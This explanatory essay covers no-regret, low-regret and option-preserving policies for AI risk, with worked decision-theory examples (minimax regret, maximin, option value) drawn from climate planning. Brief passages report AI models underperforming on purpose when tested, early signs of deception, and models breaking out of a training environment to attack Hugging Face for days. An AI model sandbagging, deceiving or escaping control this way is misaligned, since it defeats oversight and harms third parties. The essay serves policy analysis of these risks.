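# No-regret and option-preserving policies for acting on ambiguous evidence of AI risk

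## Ambiguous evidence and the choice between waiting and drastic action

No-regret and option-preserving policies are measures that a government or company can adopt before it knows how dangerous a technology will be. A no-regret measure leaves society at least as well off as doing nothing would, whatever the facts turn out to be. An option-preserving policy keeps later courses of action available, or creates new ones, while evidence accumulates. Engineers and officials have long used both in planning for climate change, where they had to build for conditions they could not forecast. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar difficulty because the systems change quickly, some of the most feared harms have never occurred, and informed people interpret the available evidence differently.

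Public debate is often limited to two options. Governments can wait for better evidence and accept whatever harm occurs in the meantime, or they can take drastic action, such as a ban or a long halt on developing the most capable systems, and accept the loss of benefits if the danger proves small.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the standard statement of this problem in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures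 if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious damage if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave the dilemma open.

Part of the delay comes from testing. Developers and outside researchers test AI models before release, but passing these tests is weak evidence of safety because the results do not reliably predict what happens in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested.

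Limited access to information is another obstacle. Developers know what data they used, what problems arose in training and how their internal systems perform, but keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Lawmaking is also slower than AI development, since the best systems improve from month to month while a major statute takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

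In 2025, several companies tested whether new models could help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models could give meaningful help, but the companies could not rule it out. They released the models with additional safeguards. It is still unclear how far practical barriers, such as the need for materials and laboratory skill, would stop a novice even with a model's help.

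Evidence is thinner for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The dilemma is most acute for these risks, which include some of the most serious.

### One set of incidents, two readings

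New evidence does not always narrow the disagreement. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's AI models had broken out of their training environment during an exercise. They and many other AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) had spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later reported further hacking incidents.

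*Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, treats these events as a sign that AI development is advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. It cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 editorial in The Korea Times, says the same incidents call for "prudence more than panic". It says follow-up analyses traced them largely to flaws in oversight and engineering, which companies can reduce with known practices such as better isolation of test systems and continuous monitoring.

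Neither piece is research, and they hardly disagree about what happened. The editorial attributes it to ordinary causes, while the opinion article considers what the next lapse might lead to with more capable systems. Both can be partly right, because a flaw may be easy to repair and still show what a system does when someone makes a mistake. The editorial also favours outside audits, confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and stronger defences for critical infrastructure, which a more alarmed reader could also support.

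Evidence of AI risk is accumulating and changing opinion, but it has not led to firm conclusions about the future. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a February interview, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had some empirical support, including early signs of deception in AI models. Around the beginning of December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the British prime minister told members of parliament that the world was approaching a tipping point, but his government's AI Security Institute said it remained "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress.

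### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. As Nordström (2021) explains in *AI under great uncertainty*, a person decides under risk when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when those probabilities are unknown or do not exist. An insurer that covers houses against fire faces risk, because it has records of many fires. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems permanently escaping human control.

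Ambiguity is a separate difficulty. In the political analysis that Nordström summarises, it arises when people frame the same issue differently, as in the two readings of the Hugging Face attack. More facts may not help much, since each side can fit them into its own frame. (Economists often use "ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean unknown probabilities.)

Deep uncertainty is broader than either. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND on how to plan decades ahead. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

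- which models describe how the main forces at work affect one another;
- which probabilities to attach to the important variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI policy has trouble with each of these. Experts do not know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, so their model of how capability leads to harm is incomplete. Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI range from negligible to above one in ten. Even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about how long to delay useful medical or scientific applications for a small reduction in catastrophic risk.

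Under these conditions a forecast is a poor basis for policy. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to one best guess may fail when events unfold unexpectedly. Lempert's later essay, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), adds that relying on prediction can undermine both the decision and public trust. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. The guide it presents proposes that policymakers spend less effort on estimating probabilities and more on reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt.

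How much waiting would help depends on the kind of uncertainty. Nordström uses a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which more information may resolve uncertainty about the state of the world but will not necessarily resolve uncertainty about what is possible or where the limits of the problem lie. Uncertainty about values can remain no matter how much data is collected. She writes about AI in public services, a narrower subject than catastrophic risk, but the point applies to both. Even factual questions stay open unless someone collects the answers, which is one reason some scholars want policymakers to seek evidence as well as follow it.

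### The two errors

A government deciding under such uncertainty can make two kinds of error. It can regulate a harmless technology (a false positive) or leave a harmful one unregulated (a false negative).

Regulating a harmless technology does harm mainly by delaying or preventing its benefits, for instance in healthcare, research and education. Companies also spend money on compliance that protects nobody, and a rule may remain after its justification has gone because officials and firms have organised themselves around it. Even where the danger is real, a rule may not work as intended. Some governance schemes apply extra scrutiny to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers questions, which may weaken such thresholds.

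When a society leaves a harmful technology alone, it suffers the harm and also loses time it could have used to prepare. After floods killed almost 2,000 people in the south-west of the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch immediately began to strengthen their dikes and build storm surge barriers, and Climate Change Post reports that the programme took about half a century to complete. How long a government can safely wait depends on the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. A clear warning two years before the harm is too late if preparation takes five years.

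The situation also changes while governments wait. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to figures that Régis and colleagues cite. Some steps are also irreversible. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies.

Climate planners face the same two errors. Hallegatte (2010) describes a case in which Paris must choose how to adapt between 2010 and 2025, before it learns what its future climate will be. If the city prepares for heat that never arrives, it has spent money on unnecessary work. If it fails to prepare and the heat comes, residents face higher energy costs and less comfort, and the city faces large bills for refitting its buildings. Better analysis in 2010 could have helped planners find measures that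 limited the losses from either mistake, though it could not have shown them which one they were about to make.

### Four kinds of policy

Such measures differ in what they promise, and writers on the subject often blur the differences.

A **no-regret measure** leaves society at least as well off as inaction would in every scenario under consideration. Repairing leaks in a city's water pipes is an example, provided that the repairs cost less than the water they save. The repairs lower the utility's costs even if the climate does not become drier, and the saved water is more valuable if it does.

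A **low-regret measure** has large benefits if it is needed and only small downsides if it isn't. A storm-warning system, for example, requires spending on instruments, staff and drills every year. That spending brings little return during a run of calm years, but the system can save many times that amount in one bad storm.

A **robust policy** performs acceptably over a wide range of futures, even if it is best in none of them. Hallegatte gives the example of drainage in Copenhagen built with a "safety margin" of more capacity than present rainfall requires. Planners would choose a different size of drain if they knew the future rainfall exactly, but because they do not, they can accept some waste in exchange for fewer floods.

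An **option-preserving policy** keeps later choices available. A town can build a low sea wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one, then decide whether to raise it when more is known about the sea. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* describes a cheaper version, in which the authorities prepare only the land at first and build the dike once it is clearly needed. If it is never needed, they can sell the land or use it for something else.

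The categories overlap, but a policy can belong to one without belonging to the others. Strong foundations cost extra even if the town never raises its wall, so building them preserves an option without being a no-regret measure. "No-regret" also uses the word differently from decision theory, where regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given state and what the best available policy would have achieved there. A no-regret measure only has to do as well as inaction, so it can still have high regret in the decision-theory sense, as when a town that has only repaired its pipes faces a severe drought. "No-regret learning" in machine learning is a separate concept that refers to algorithms whose average regret shrinks towards zero over many repeated decisions.

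### "No regrets" in climate policy

The phrase became common around 1990, when governments disagreed about whether the science justified paying for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In January 1989 James Baker, the new US secretary of state, told a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that countries should start with steps that made sense on other grounds, such as greater energy efficiency. The IPCC's second assessment report, completed in 1995, defined no-regret measures as those whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equalled or exceeded their cost to society, not counting the benefit to the climate. The report also gave reasons to go further, including risk aversion and the precautionary principle.

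In those years the phrase mostly concerned reducing emissions. Writers on adaptation, which means adjusting to the climate that actually arrives, were developing related ideas. In *Weathering climate change*, Fankhauser, Smith and Tol recommended flexibility, resilience and better information, and considered precautionary adjustments for long-lived investments that are hard to undo. Stéphane Hallegatte later put no-regret strategies first among five methods in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), and defined them as those that "yield benefits even in absence of climate change". The others included reversible choices and safety margins. In his 2010 presentation, he counted most disaster risk reduction and better building standards as no-regret.

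The IPCC's 2012 special report on extreme events preferred the term "low-regrets" for measures, such as early-warning systems, that bring benefits under the present climate and a range of future ones. This softer term is easier to defend because few public measures cost nothing in every future. The World Bank study *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, rejected the search for a single best method and concluded that the right approach depends on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability.

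This history is a warning for AI policy, because a government could use the phrase "no regrets" to justify either starting work before the science was settled or avoiding anything expensive. A similar worry motivates recent calls for "radical optionality", under which governments would invest heavily now in their ability to act on AI later.

### Three evidence states

When comparing policies across possible futures, it is more useful to sort those futures by how the facts about risk turn out than by how fast AI capabilities advance. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. But harm also depends on safeguards and people's behaviour, so a modest system used carelessly could do much more damage than fast progress with strong safeguards. The three evidence states below capture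 the main differences.

| Evidence state | How the facts turn out | Result of waiting | Result of drastic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Harms stay limited and repairable, and ordinary law and engineering can handle them | Little is lost | Society gives up large benefits for little protection |
| Moderate | Serious harms recur, such as costly cyberattacks, but society can absorb them and recover | Avoidable damage builds up | Some damage is avoidable this way, at a high price |
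| Severe | Harm is catastrophic or irreversible, for example from a biological weapon or a lasting loss of control over AI systems | The damage may be beyond repair | The cost is small beside the harm averted, if the action works |

The boundaries between the states are rough, and different risks may belong in different rows. For example, AI-enabled fraud could prove moderate while loss of control proves benign. The states also have no probabilities assigned to them, so someone who thinks the severe state very unlikely and someone who expects it can use the same three rows. They can agree on a measure that does well in all three states without first agreeing on which one will occur.

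## How to tell whether a measure is no-regret

To find out whether a measure is no-regret, an analyst compares outcomes with and without it in each evidence state. Decision theorists set out this comparison as a table. Each row is a policy, each column is a state, and each cell holds a payoff, a number for how well society fares under that policy in that state.

### An invented example

The example below and its numbers are invented. A government can wait, adopt an information package (transparency duties, incident reporting and public capacity to evaluate AI systems), or introduce strict licensing, which requires developers to get official permission to train or release an advanced model. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, with zero set as the result of waiting in the benign state. Regrets are in brackets.

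| Policy | Benign | Moderate | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | −20 (12) | −100 (80) | 80 |
| Information package | −1 (1) | −8 (0) | −40 (20) | 20 |
| Strict licensing | −30 (30) | −22 (14) | −20 (0) | 30 |

The package causes a loss of 1 in the benign state, where staff write and read reports that contain nothing alarming. In the severe state, it reduces the loss from 100 to 40 because officials notice the danger sooner. Licensing reduces the severe-state loss to 20 but sacrifices benefits worth 30 in the benign state.

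The formula for regret is:

R(a, s) = (max over a′ of U(a′, s)) − U(a, s)

Here U(a, s) is the payoff of policy a in state s, and "max over a′" means the highest payoff of any available policy in that state. In the severe state, licensing has the highest payoff, −20. The package's payoff there is −40, so its regret is 20. Regret is never negative, and the best policy in a state has zero regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a policy's largest regret as its maximum distance from the best achievable result.

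### The strict test

In the table, a no-regret measure never has a lower payoff than waiting. If its payoff is also higher in at least one state, it "weakly dominates" waiting. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, the only rule that deserves universal acceptance is never to choose a weakly dominated action. Few decision theorists would object to this rule, but the hard part, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), is choosing among the actions that remain.

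The package fails the strict test by one unit in the benign state, so it is only low-regret, even though it saves 60 in the severe state. Licensing fails in both the benign state and the moderate one, where it is slightly worse than waiting.

But if incident reports also help companies fix ordinary software faults, and this side benefit is worth 2 in the benign state, the package's payoff there rises from −1 to 1 and the package becomes no-regret. The government can then rule out waiting without estimating any probability. Whether a real measure is no-regret can therefore depend on small costs and side benefits that have little to do with catastrophe.

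To test for dominance, we only have to judge whether a measure is better or worse in each state, so people who disagree about how terrible the severe state would be can still agree that a measure passes. But the test ignores the size of gains and losses. A measure that costs nothing and saves 1 passes, while one that costs 1 and may save 60 fails. The test also can't settle the choice between the package and licensing, because each is better than the other in at least one state.

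### Rules for choosing among the rest

Under minimax regret, one rule for this choice, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 80 for waiting, 20 for the package and 30 for licensing, so it would choose the package. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) traces the rule to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951, and notes that regret treats the two errors symmetrically, so each counts according to the welfare lost. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) gave part of the credit to his colleague Abraham Wald, who had "more than foreshadowed" the idea.

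Expected utility is the standard alternative. The government multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state, adds up the results and chooses the policy with the highest total. To keep the arithmetic short, take only the benign and severe states, and let p be the probability of the severe one:

- Waiting has an expected payoff of −100p.
- The package has −1(1 − p) − 40p, which equals −1 − 39p.
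- Licensing has −30(1 − p) − 20p, which equals −30 + 10p.

Licensing has a higher expected payoff than the package when 49p is greater than 29, that is, when p is above about 59%. Waiting is better than the package only when p is below about 1.6%. A government that maximizes expected utility therefore only has to judge whether p is between about 1.6% and 59%, and doesn't need a precise forecast. People with very different views of AI could agree that p is in that range.

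Maximin, a more pessimistic rule, compares only the worst payoff of each option. These are −100 for waiting, −40 for the package and −30 for licensing, so the government would choose licensing. Unlike minimax regret, with which it is easily confused, maximin ignores what was achievable in each state. If there were a fourth state so disastrous that waiting and the package both lost 1,000 and licensing lost 999, maximin would choose licensing because of that difference of 1. Under minimax regret, waiting and the package would each have a regret of only 1 in that state.

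Savage also thought it absurd that maximin can make evidence useless. In his example, a person suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs 1 unit, while the old one is worth 1 if it is sound, but he loses 10 if it breaks. Under maximin he must throw the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because no test excludes the worst case entirely. Maximin can also ignore evidence in favour of a new policy. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well the present policy works but has only partial evidence about a new one. Under maximin the planner always keeps the present policy, whatever the evidence, whereas under minimax regret the planner may choose either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximin typically produces such "no-data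 rules". This is a serious fault in a rule for AI policy, where much of the effort goes into gathering evidence.

Economists who model climate policy have reached a similar view. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they chose the option with the lowest worst-case cost and 0.329 when they chose the one with the lowest worst-case regret. The advantage is small, and it comes from artificial problems.

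Satisficing means setting a minimum standard and accepting any policy that meets it. If the government will tolerate a loss of up to 50 in any state, both the package and licensing qualify, but if the limit is 35, only licensing does. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs that set the standard at a 95% chance of fully meeting demand for water in any year. The analysts worked backwards from that standard to find which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss it. Computer searches over many futures often rely on such standards. The weakness of satisficing is that someone has to choose the standard, and in the AI example that choice determines which policies qualify.

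### Two reversals

The package's advantage under minimax regret is fragile. If it leaves a loss of 60 in the severe state instead of 40, its regret there rises from 20 to 40, and the government should choose licensing, whose largest regret is still 30. The two policies tie when the package leaves a loss of 50. This reversal is reasonable because the package has become worse. The estimate of how much early information would help in a catastrophe deserves the most scrutiny, because the case for the package depends on it and nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

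The second reversal is stranger because adding a policy that the government rejects changes which policy it should choose. The new policy is a moratorium, a complete halt to the development of advanced systems, with payoffs of −80, −60 and 0. The other policies have their original payoffs. The moratorium is the best policy in the severe state, so every other policy has 20 more regret there. The package's largest regret rises to 40. Licensing's regret in the severe state rises from 0 to 20, but its largest regret is still the 30 it has in the benign state. The government should therefore switch from the package to licensing, while rejecting the moratorium because its largest regret is 80.

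Adding an option can also push the decision towards inaction. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of subsidised AI development, which would gain 80 in the benign state and lose 100 in each of the others. Waiting then has the smallest maximum regret, although it had the largest before the programme was proposed.

| Policy | Original example | Weaker package | Moratorium added | Crash programme added |
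|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 80 | 80 | 100 | **80** |
| Information package | **20** | 40 | 40 | 81 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | **30** | **30** | 110 |
| Added option | – | – | 80 | 92 |

The figures are largest regrets, with the smallest in each column in bold.

### The dispute over minimax regret

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a principle decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage illustrated the problem with a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken because the butcher also has geese. He agreed that this would be absurd if minimax regret were supposed to identify the best action, but he defended minimax regret only as a "rule of thumb" for situations in which nobody can say what is best.

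Anderson and Zachary prove that the problem is general. If a policy is the cheapest in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed option can make it the minimax-regret choice, as the crash programme does for waiting. They also prove that, under mild conditions and with at least three options, any rule based on regrets either violates Chernoff's principle or amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Such a rule can therefore avoid the defect only by bringing probabilities back in. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, applies minimax regret to climate policy and also tries the lowest average regret. A simple average avoids the menu problem but is equivalent to expected utility with equal probabilities for all the states.

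The defect matters in practice because the people who propose options often have an interest in the result. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to begin. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms may be able to manipulate the outcome where they submit the projects. In AI policy, a company or campaign group could do the same by proposing an extreme measure that it does not expect anyone to adopt.

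Manski doesn't accept that menu dependence disqualifies minimax regret. He points out that Chernoff gave no argument for his principle beyond his own sense of what is reasonable, and did not show that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. Manski's example is a farmer who must plant corn or soy, or leave the field empty, without knowing future prices. The farmer wants a good profit from this field and doesn't care whether his choice fits with what he would have chosen from a different list of crops. Similarly, a government that does not know the probabilities needs a reasonable choice from the policies it actually has. Minimax regret offers one by limiting how far the government can fall short of the best policy in any state. Manski does not say that everyone must use it. He thinks that any undominated choice is rational when the probabilities are unknown, and that expected utility has no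 special status. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls minimax methods the most widely used in the theoretical literature on policy choice since Manski's 2004 work.

Defenders of expected utility reply that consistency is worth having. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must act as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret can violate such conditions even in simple cases. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which a planner who uses minimax regret to compare three options two at a time prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

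A government that switches from the package to licensing when the moratorium becomes available is acting as if it had become much more worried about AI, although it has learned nothing about the danger. If the only possible states are benign and severe, the package has the highest expected payoff when the probability of the severe state is between 1.6% and 59%. Once the moratorium is available, licensing has the highest expected payoff only when that probability is between 59% and about 71%.

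This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the government can settle on a probability, which the parties may be unable to do under deep uncertainty. Some effects of the menu are also rational. If a moratorium could prevent all loss in the severe state, comparing the package with it shows how much harm the package would leave. If no government could enforce a moratorium, its payoff of 0 is unattainable and it should not be on the menu. Other decision rules also have faults. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a good rule should have and noted that none of the commonly used rules has all of them. A sensible precaution is to calculate regrets for several realistic menus and distrust a recommendation that changes from one to the next.

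Savage also adapted the rule for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each member calculates how far each policy falls short of the one they consider best, and the group chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of the severe state at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 80%. On the original menu, the optimist prefers waiting and the pessimist prefers licensing. The package falls short by 0.39 for the optimist and 10.2 for the pessimist. Licensing falls short by 28.9 for the optimist, and waiting falls short by 58 for the pessimist.

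Menu dependence seems less odd when a group is choosing. Savage remarks that a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. But he also called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred do. Members could also gain by exaggerating their views, and the losing side might not keep to the agreement once the facts were known.

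A planner can sometimes mix policies instead of choosing one. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two options and real ambiguity, the minimax-regret solution is always a mixture of both where mixing is possible. If the package and licensing were the only options, the government would apply licensing to about 41% of the industry and the package to the rest, which would reduce the largest regret to about 12. This assumes that payoffs change in proportion to the share of the industry each policy covers. That might hold for fraud or ordinary accidents, but a single unlicensed developer could cause a catastrophe.

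### Choosing the states, options and baseline

All these rules start from a finished table, so someone must first decide what goes into it. Helgeson argues that this step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. Philosophers and decision theorists have given it less attention than the choice of rule, while engineers and policy analysts have developed practical methods for it.

The result can depend on which states planners list. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners set several continuous quantities, such as the capacities of power lines, only a few scenarios determine the minimax choice. Under certain conditions, the number of these scenarios is at most one more than the number of quantities. Planners who adopt minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. In the AI example, no policy in the original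 table has its largest regret in the moderate state, so officials could work hard to refine their estimates for that state without affecting the decision.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, warn that if the list of states is too short, some policies will wrongly appear to be dominated, and if it is too long, some policies that deserve rejection will survive. A no-regret claim is especially vulnerable to a list that is too short. For example, if the list included a state in which attackers use the published evaluations and the package does more harm than waiting, the package would no longer be no-regret, even with its side benefit of 2. Its supporters can keep the label only if they have good grounds for leaving that state out.

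Dominitz and Manski propose a less rigid approach, in which the analyst gives each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 that expresses how seriously to take it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one. The analyst then multiplies each regret by the degree for its state. If the severe state has a degree of 0.5 and the others have 1, the package is again the choice from the menu that includes the moratorium. Its largest weighted regret is 20, compared with 30 for licensing. The analyst can also include a residual "none of the above" state if they can set limits on how good or bad its outcomes might be. This approach makes the judgement about far-fetched states visible, but people who could not agree on probabilities may not agree on these degrees either.

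A short list of broad states can also hide differences within a state. The severe state in the example covers both a biological attack and a lasting loss of control over AI systems. An information package might help much more with one than with the other, but the example gives the whole state a single payoff of −40. Helgeson notes that coarse states move uncertainty into the outcomes rather than removing it. This uncertainty can matter because, as the first reversal shows, the recommendation changes once the loss passes 50.

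The options are equally open to dispute. Nordström argues that because the definition of AI is vague, decision-makers may not know the scope of the problem and so cannot list the options properly. Helgeson observes that decision theory includes little about where options come from, even though a policy must be thought of before anyone can choose it.

The analyst also has to choose a baseline. Regrets do not depend on where the zero point lies, because adding the same amount to every policy's payoff in one state leaves them all unchanged. The strict no-regret test, however, gives inaction a special status. Decision theorists usually try to avoid singling out one policy this way, since it can prejudge the choice. Helgeson describes how analysts who do start from an existing policy respond that they can repeat the exercise from different starting points.

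In the example, introducing licensing fails the no-regret test for a country without it, because the country would lose 30 in the benign state. Replacing licensing with the package also fails for a country that already has licensing, because the country would lose a further 20 in the severe state. Used alone, the test would leave both countries with their existing policies.

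## When keeping options open is worth its cost

The rules in the previous section treat policy as a single choice, but governments can often act in steps and learn between them. Option value is the gain from being able to decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. It can justify a measure that does little good by itself, such as a monitoring programme. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land and investment, then found that its implications are less clear when both action and inaction are hard to undo.

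### The forest and the factory

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk take irreversible steps too often if they replace uncertain future benefits with their averages.

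The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a simplified version. A government can permanently clear a forest for farming, or preserve it now and decide later whether to clear it. If the forest turns out to be valuable, for instance because it contains useful genetic material, preserving it throughout is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, preserving it throughout is worth 60 and clearing it later is still worth 140.

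If the two cases are equally likely, permanent preservation has an expected value of 190. Waiting to see which case is true has an expected value of 230, because the government can then keep a valuable forest or clear an ordinary one. The ability to decide later adds 40 and makes immediate clearing harder to justify, since clearing now has to be worth more than 230 instead of 190.

The general formula is:

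Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the uncertain payoffs of the two later choices, and E means expected value. The first term is the expected payoff from learning the facts before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff from choosing on averages alone. Option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what she learns.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. If the firm builds now, its expected profit is 20, so by the standard calculation it should build. But if it waits to see how prices move, and builds only if the factory will be worth 180, its expected profit is 40, ignoring sales lost while it waits. A firm that invests now gives up the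 option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count the value of that option as part of the cost of investing.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest and factory models are mathematically equivalent. The option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still change her decision in response. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for firms, which should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information it would bring.

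Researchers have rarely measured option value in environmental decisions, and the few results differ. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa required compensation for committing now instead of learning for another year, and the amount was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

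### The irreversibility effect

The irreversibility effect is the tendency for expected learning to favour choices that preserve flexibility. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines it by comparing two planners, one of whom expects more informative evidence than the other. The effect exists if that planner's best initial choice is at least as flexible as the other's. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear a forest, and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen.

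The result is less certain for the many policies that are matters of degree. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a good that people enjoy now but that may later prove toxic, with damage that depends on how much has accumulated. If people expect better science, they expect to manage the danger better, so they worry less and consume more now. But their future consumption also becomes less certain, because it will depend on what scientists discover. Prudent people respond by consuming less now, much as they might save more if their future income were uncertain.

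Which response is stronger depends on people's preferences. If the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, better information calls for more caution today only when absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people prepare for uncertainty, and risk aversion measures how much they dislike it. For a utility function v, the condition is −v‴/v″ > 2(−v″/v′). In a common family of utility functions, this condition holds when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, but published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

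Gollier and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation. With a coefficient of 0.5, better information reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With a coefficient of 2 and no such limit, better information increased early consumption.

Narain and colleagues think the effect is more common than these results suggest. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are "somewhat special" and probably unimportant. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more practical test, in which the effect holds if greater flexibility makes information more valuable to the decision-maker. Information about a dangerous AI model, for example, is more useful to a developer that can still withdraw the model than to one that has published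 its weights.

### When both mistakes are hard to undo

The forest example has only one irreversible step, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait. In environmental regulation, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) contrasts the sunk costs of regulation with its "sunk benefits". A power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But regulation may also prevent permanent damage. This sunk benefit is a reason to act early, even when the policy fails a conventional cost-benefit test.

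In one version of Pindyck's model, a government can permanently end emissions at an unrecoverable cost, while the harm from pollution changes unpredictably. The government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which a conventional calculation would favour action. The number γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows, which raises the multiplier. With a discount rate of 4% and harm that has no trend but a yearly volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm must reach twice the conventional threshold. Longer-lasting pollution lowers the conventional threshold but does not change the multiplier.

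Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the same tension between emitting less now to avoid irreversible damage and spending less on pollution controls that could turn out to be useless. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, which Pindyck summarises, faster learning favours lower initial emissions if the policy has no sunk costs. If some costs are sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of emissions.

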